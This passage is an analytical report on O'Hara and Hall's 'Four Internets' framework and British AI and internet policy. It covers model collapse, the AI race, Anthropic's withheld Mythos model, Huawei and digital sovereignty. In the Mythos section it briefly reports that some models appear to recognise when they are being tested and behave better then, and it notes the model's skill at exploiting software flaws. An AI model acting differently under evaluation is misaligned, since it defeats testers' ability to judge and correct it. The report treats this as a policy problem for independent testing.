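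The evidence for the second step is mixed. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose the rarer parts of the original data and eventually produce nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that same year that the damage stays limited if developers add the generated data to the original data instead of replacing it. Generated data can be useful if errors are filtered out. AlphaProof, for example, learned partly from its own proofs after the proof checker Lean had verified them. Nobody can check ordinary web pages that way, so pollution remains a reasonable fear for news or medical advice.

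O'Hara and Hall call the result a tragedy of the commons, after the herders who each gain by adding a cow to a shared pasture until they ruin it. In the standard version, the herders are rational, and only an agreement or an outside rule can save the pasture. O'Hara and Hall deny that AI companies are in this position, because they consider the case for racing unfounded. They therefore seek a solution in virtue ethics, which focuses on people's character, and in responsible AI, a movement for ethical practice from design to deployment. O'Hara had written in January that the ethical actor is the individual developer, not the corporation. He and Hall doubt that the industry will let the remedy work.

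This last step is the weakest. Other researchers share the doubts about the goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-star Goal of AI Research* that people disagree about what AGI means and that pursuing it feeds hype and obscures worthwhile work. But a company can doubt that AGI is near and still race, because a better model wins customers now. The mathematical results also make the ambition look less unfounded. If commercial rivalry drives the race, a conscientious developer who delays a release may lose the market to a less careful one. O'Hara concedes that nobody can be forced to be virtuous.

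### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to release it to the public. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports Anthropic's view that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave a closed group of partners access through Project Glasswing, which the University of Queensland's *Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing* (2026) describes as a coalition including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Apple and Cisco.

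O'Hara and Hall wrote a 2026 policy paper about the episode, *Mythos and Project Glasswing: Their Significance*. Hall also discussed it, without O'Hara, before the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee a week after the announcement. In the committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), she accuses AI companies of crying wolf and recalls that in February 2019 OpenAI called a model too dangerous to release. She grants that Anthropic was being careful to some extent, but also sees "a huge element of hype".

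Anthropic's commercial interest in the announcement does not make the danger imaginary. The University of Queensland reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos was far more successful than earlier models at turning software bugs into working attacks. At launch, the company rated the risk of Mythos acting harmfully on its own as very low, though the model might still do harm when following human instructions.

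In January O'Hara had called the existential threat from AGI a "non-problem", partly because he saw no evidence that superintelligent systems would pursue harmful goals on their own. A model that attacks software on someone's orders needs no goals of its own, so doubts about the existential threat are no reason to dismiss the threat of such attacks. O'Hara also accepts that AI systems may behave unpredictably and against human interests. He thinks developers cannot program this out and that testing will be "far more use".

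Mythos also shows the limit of regulating AI at the point of use. A criminal who uses such a model to break into a hospital's network is already breaking British law, and a sector regulator can add little. The decisions that matter, about who gets the model and after what tests, come earlier. Anthropic made those decisions for Mythos, which in terms of the Five AIMS is a Commercial arrangement, even if its purpose was to protect software that everyone uses.

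Hall told the committee that companies can release anything to the public, and she wants independent testing before release. She considers the AI Security Institute the best of its kind in the world and thinks Britain could lead a new industry in testing AI products. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, argues that the British and EU approaches could together be a model for the public response. The EU has legal powers over developers, and Britain has experienced testers. However, some models show signs of recognising when they are being tested and may behave better then than they would elsewhere, which makes testing difficult even for good testers.

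### Too much regulation or too little?

In 2025 O'Hara and Hall warned that excessive regulation might suppress innovation and keep AI out of poorer countries. In 2026 they worried that competition was pushing safety aside. The two positions do not strictly conflict, because the remedy they proposed was better conduct rather than more law. But they doubt that the industry will adopt it, which leaves the problem unsolved.

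Their own three questions offer a better way to reconcile the two. The 2025 warning was mainly about uses of AI. They feared privacy concerns would block socially useful research, caution would slow medicine, and unease about black boxes would keep AI out of public administration. The 2026 worry is about harm that AI itself causes through generative models, their training data and the decision to release them. A government could require the few largest developers to label generated material and submit new models for testing, while leaving hospitals and retailers to existing regulators. O'Hara has not proposed this, but it is consistent with his preference for testing and his objection to badly targeted rules.

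The cost would be a barrier to new competitors, so the duties would have to depend on what a model can do or how large its developer is. O'Hara suspects that established companies like ethical codes partly because the codes raise start-ups' expenses. He and Hall wrote in 2025 that governments should not trade AI's benefits against "tail risks", meaning unlikely catastrophes. The ability of models like Mythos to find and exploit software flaws already exists, so it is a better argument for such a rule than human extinction.

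## Britain's position between the American, European and Chinese models

British data protection law is largely Bourgeois, while British policy on AI is closer to the Commercial strategy, so it is hard to say which model the country follows. O'Hara gave a keynote on the Four Internets at a Westminster conference on digital policy for "Global Britain" on 27 February 2020, four weeks after Britain left the EU. According to the University of Southampton's *WSI Director Speaks to Parliamentarians at Portcullis House* (2020), the discussion over lunch turned particularly to where the UK stood in his scheme. He seems never to have published a direct answer, but he and Hall hold that every government mixes the models, and British policy is a good example.

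### Online harms

O'Hara and Hall's 2020 article grouped the Online Harms White Paper with the GDPR. *Geopolitical Drivers of Personal Data* (Smart, Chu and colleagues, 2019), which O'Hara co-wrote, had already quoted the white paper to illustrate the Bourgeois model. The passage is less purely Bourgeois than this use implies, because ministers wanted Britain to be not only the "safest place in the world to go online" but also the best place to start a digital business, which is a Commercial aim. They argued that the two aims went together because regulation would restore public confidence. O'Hara makes a similar argument about data trusts.

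The proposals led to the Online Safety Act of 2023, and British rules have since become stricter. In June 2026 the government banned under-16s from using social media. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) describes the ban as going further than Australia's. By O'Hara and Hall's definitions, the ban is more Paternal than the original white paper, because it forbids a use of the internet and gives nobody a right to enforce against a platform. Most people, though, accept more paternalism towards children than towards adults.

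Samuele Fratini and colleagues also place Britain between state control and market competition, in a group with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The House of Lords Library cites their classification in a July 2026 briefing on digital sovereignty.

### Huawei

In January 2020 the British government decided that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, could supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of the country's 5G networks. The United States then cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for its future products. In July the government reversed its decision, requiring operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove what they had by the end of 2027.

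The *Policy Question* chapter on Huawei in O'Hara and Hall's 2021 book asks whether the company's equipment threatens Western security. They find little evidence that Huawei acts directly for the Chinese government. They are more concerned that it works under the Paternal model, in which a company must follow government policy whatever its managers prefer. They add that many Western governments, citing national security, refused Huawei's products despite their quality or gave in to American pressure.

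The chapter's abstract refers to Western governments in general, but the order of events suggests that American pressure mattered a great deal in Britain. Little new evidence about Huawei's conduct emerged between January and July. The removal may still have been justified, because network equipment stays in use for years and a future Chinese government might demand more of Huawei than the present one does. But that risk was the same in January, when ministers thought they could manage it.

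None of the models fully explains the decision on Huawei. A supporter of the Open model would ask whether the equipment met common standards, and a supporter of the Commercial model would let the operators buy what they liked. A Bourgeois government would probably rely on inspection, which Britain had tried since 2010 at a centre in Banbury where specialists examined Huawei's products. Instead, the state overrode a commercial choice for security reasons. That method was somewhat Paternal, although the aim was to keep China, the main example of the Paternal model, out of the network. The pressure to act came from the United States, where the Commercial model originated.

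### The "Axis of Incivility"

O'Hara's Bright Blue essay, written about a year before the Huawei decision, helps to explain why a country like Britain comes under such pressure. He finds merit in all four models but expects them to get caught up in their backers' contest for recognition and power.

He calls the worst offenders the "Axis of Incivility", meaning states that combine aggressive nationalism with impatience with due process at home and abroad. The founders are the United States, China and Russia, and the other members are Egypt, Hungary, India, Iran, Israel, the Philippines, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Britain is not on the list. Some entries are out of date (Poland's nationalist government lost office in 2023), but the list still makes it hard to treat each model as belonging to one bloc, because it includes the homes of the Open, Commercial and Paternal models as well as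 two members of the EU.

O'Hara expects little from these governments, which are "not looking for win-wins". He still wants governance that accommodates differing views and protects open standards, dignity and privacy.

O'Hara does not say what this means for a middle-sized country, but his premises suggest part of an answer. Britain cannot force the larger powers to agree, but it can protect dignity and privacy in its own law and refuse technical standards that would tie it to one bloc. It can also defend the informal bodies that run the internet, where engineers and companies have influence as well as governments. In the last chapter of the 2021 book, O'Hara and Hall judge that these loose arrangements are probably better than a neater, designed system or the intergovernmental structures that China and Russia favour. Britain has more to gain from the informal bodies than a superpower does,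 because a good technical proposal can succeed there without a large market behind it.

### Data rules, chips and money

Britain's position also depends on whether it can build its own AI. In an extract from the book, O'Hara and Hall call data from the internet "the fuel for Artificial Intelligence". If they are right, the rules on data help determine who can build AI.

O'Hara's chapter on AI describes how each model affects AI development. The GDPR makes it harder to accumulate data for training AI systems, so the Bourgeois model may hold back Europe's AI industry. The Commercial model lets companies make money from the data they hold and leaves privacy to contract, in practice the privacy policies that users accept. It also rewards integration, since a company that knows what people search for, watch and buy can learn more by combining the three, and this favours large firms. The Paternal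 model rewards integration too, and gives the state ways to put privately held data to national use. The Open model favours open data, which would help developers who have no data of their own.

Two years earlier, O'Hara had co-written a more cautious account. Smart and colleagues compare data to oil, which is no use without an engine, and suggest that advanced chips may matter as much as data or more. They cite a Microsoft speech-recognition system that took about a year to build with graphics processors and, by its developer's estimate, would have taken five without them. China was thought to have the greatest advantage in data, yet in 2018 it spent over $300 billion on imported chips, more than it spent on oil. They also warn against judging data by quantity, because a system learns no more from a billion copies of one cat photograph than from a single copy.

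Later evidence fits the cautious account better. The House of Lords Library cites a Tony Blair Institute estimate that the United States and China control more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity. It also cites the *Forbes* list of the 50 most promising private AI companies in April 2026, of which 44 were American and one was British. OpenAI and Anthropic had together raised $242.6 billion, about 80 per cent of the list's total. Neither began with a search engine or a social network, and both raised money and obtained computing power from companies that had plenty. This counts against the idea that the owners of the most data would necessarily lead.

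Britain is short of cheap power as well as capital. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, report that some data-centre projects face a 15-year wait for a grid connection, and that industrial electricity costs three times as much in Britain as in the United States. Looser data protection would not fix either shortage, so it would be unlikely to produce a British rival to OpenAI.

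O'Hara's argument still holds for data that developers cannot collect from the public web. Health records are the best British example. Chatham House considers them a potentially decisive asset for medical AI, but says that fragmented systems and failures of public trust have kept them inaccessible. Changing the law would do little about either obstacle, though a well-run data trust might improve public trust.

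### The sovereignty debate of 2026

In 2021 O'Hara and Hall described a fear in India and other developing countries of supplying data as a raw material and then having to buy expensive services back from American and Chinese companies. British organisations now express a similar fear about Britain. Daws (2026) reports in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* that the council, which advises the government, warned in October 2026 that the country could become a "high-value AI customer". The trade body UKAI complained in the same month that policy was too fragmented, according to Woollacott (2026) in *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*. Most Britons now regard dependence on foreign technology as a matter of national security, according to Cawley (2026) in *Digital sovereignty should be about choice, not walls*.

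Two episodes have made the danger seem less theoretical. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him, though Microsoft says it never suspended services to the court itself. In June 2026 the American government temporarily placed export controls on two of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI faced similar restrictions on GPT-5.6.

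The British government wants more control over technology but has no general strategy for digital sovereignty. In February 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, defined AI sovereignty as having enough "strategic leverage" to secure continued access to what the country needs. He described three steps towards it: obtaining enough critical inputs such as chips, buying from a variety of suppliers, and ultimately building British products. In July he said he was more worried about narrow supply chains than about dependence on any one country. The government has committed £500 million to investment in British AI companies and £1.1 billion, partly private money, to AI hardware.

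Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July and kept Narayan as AI minister. Burnham reportedly wants to rely less on American technology, but the government has continued its policy of backing selected British companies. On 2 December Narayan named the first two winners of one scheme under this policy, in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026).

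Industry wants far more than £1.6 billion. Koopman (2026), in *Resilience or reliance*, reports that British technology bosses have called for over £20 billion of public money for AI infrastructure, which is still only about a ninth of what OpenAI and Anthropic had raised by April. The Commons Business and Trade Committee makes a more useful criticism, that ministers have not said which dependencies are unacceptable. Without such a list, nobody can tell whether either sum is the right amount.

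O'Hara does not appear to have commented on this debate. His framework suggests distinguishing the ability to change supplier from doing without foreign technology altogether, though people call both sovereignty. A government has more control if it can switch without losing its data or rebuilding its systems, and open standards make switching easier. Trying to do without foreign technology means giving up the benefits of connection, which he and Hall think all four models recognise. Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK, similarly would rather make technology open than police where it comes from, although a country that uses open software still needs a supply of chips to run it.

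### Three courses

Britain could align with the EU, align with the United States, or use its own strengths to act as a broker between the powers. After the Huawei controversy, few people in British politics would suggest aligning with China. O'Hara has not stated a preference among these three options, so the judgements here about what his framework supports are this report's own.

Chatham House's *Putting the Digital Services Tax on the table in US negotiations* (2025) describes Britain as seeking a "Goldilocks zone" between American and European regulation, and casts doubt on whether it can stay there. The case for aligning with the EU is partly about size, because its members can together impose terms on technology companies that Britain could not impose alone. The EU is also Britain's nearest neighbour and largest trading partner, and alignment would make it easier to keep data adequacy.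 The main objection is that European rules have not given Europe its own technology. The European Commission says that the EU relies on non-EU countries for over 80 per cent of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. In June 2026 it proposed new laws on chips, cloud computing and AI to reduce this dependence, but they will take years to have much effect.

O'Hara's concern for privacy and dignity favours this course, since the Bourgeois model gives them the most legal protection. His fear that European rules hold back AI counts against it, as does his and Hall's criticism of the AI Act. Britain would presumably have to copy the Act, whether or not it repeats the Brussels effect elsewhere.

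The argument for aligning with the United States is that it has the best models, most of the computing power and companies with money to spend. Under a technology agreement of September 2025, Microsoft promised £22 billion of investment and operations in Britain, and Google's parent company promised £5 billion. But the United States suspended the agreement three months later. In April 2026 President Trump threatened Britain with a "big tariff" unless it dropped its digital services tax, a 2 per cent levy on the British revenues of large search engines, social media platforms and online marketplaces. The tax raised £808 million in 2024–25. If ministers dropped it, they would have no assurance that the next American demand would be smaller.

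O'Hara values the innovation that the Commercial model has produced, and he and Hall think the United States has historically been a good steward of the internet's infrastructure. Yet he also made the United States a founder of his axis. The export controls of 2026 also conflict with the Commercial model, which leaves the owner of a product free to sell it. A president who decides which foreigners may use a private company's software is acting more like a Paternal ruler. If Britain aligned with Washington, it might therefore not be joining the Commercial model as it had hoped.

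Supporters of a broker role for Britain want it to have things that other countries need. Cavanaugh and Singer mention Britain's AI chip start-ups, its scientific models and the AI Security Institute, which was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. In its 2026 article, Chatham House recommends enough computing power at home to run critical services, and shared projects with other middle powers for the rest. It cites the British government's gov.uk website as a precedent because allied governments have reused its code.

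The objection is that this influence is fragile. Anthropic could withhold its next model from the institute, the American government could forbid the company to share it, or a larger foreign firm could buy a promising British start-up. Britain also needs a reputation for independence to act as a broker, but at the Paris AI summit in 2025 it was the only country to join the United States in refusing to sign the joint statement.

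This course fits O'Hara's framework best because it does not require Britain to adopt one model whole and it depends on the open standards he wants to preserve. The strongest reason for doubt, also found in his Bright Blue essay, is that a broker can do little between governments that do not want a bargain. Britain would probably find more willing partners in countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea, which also have to deal with larger powers, than in Washington or Beijing.
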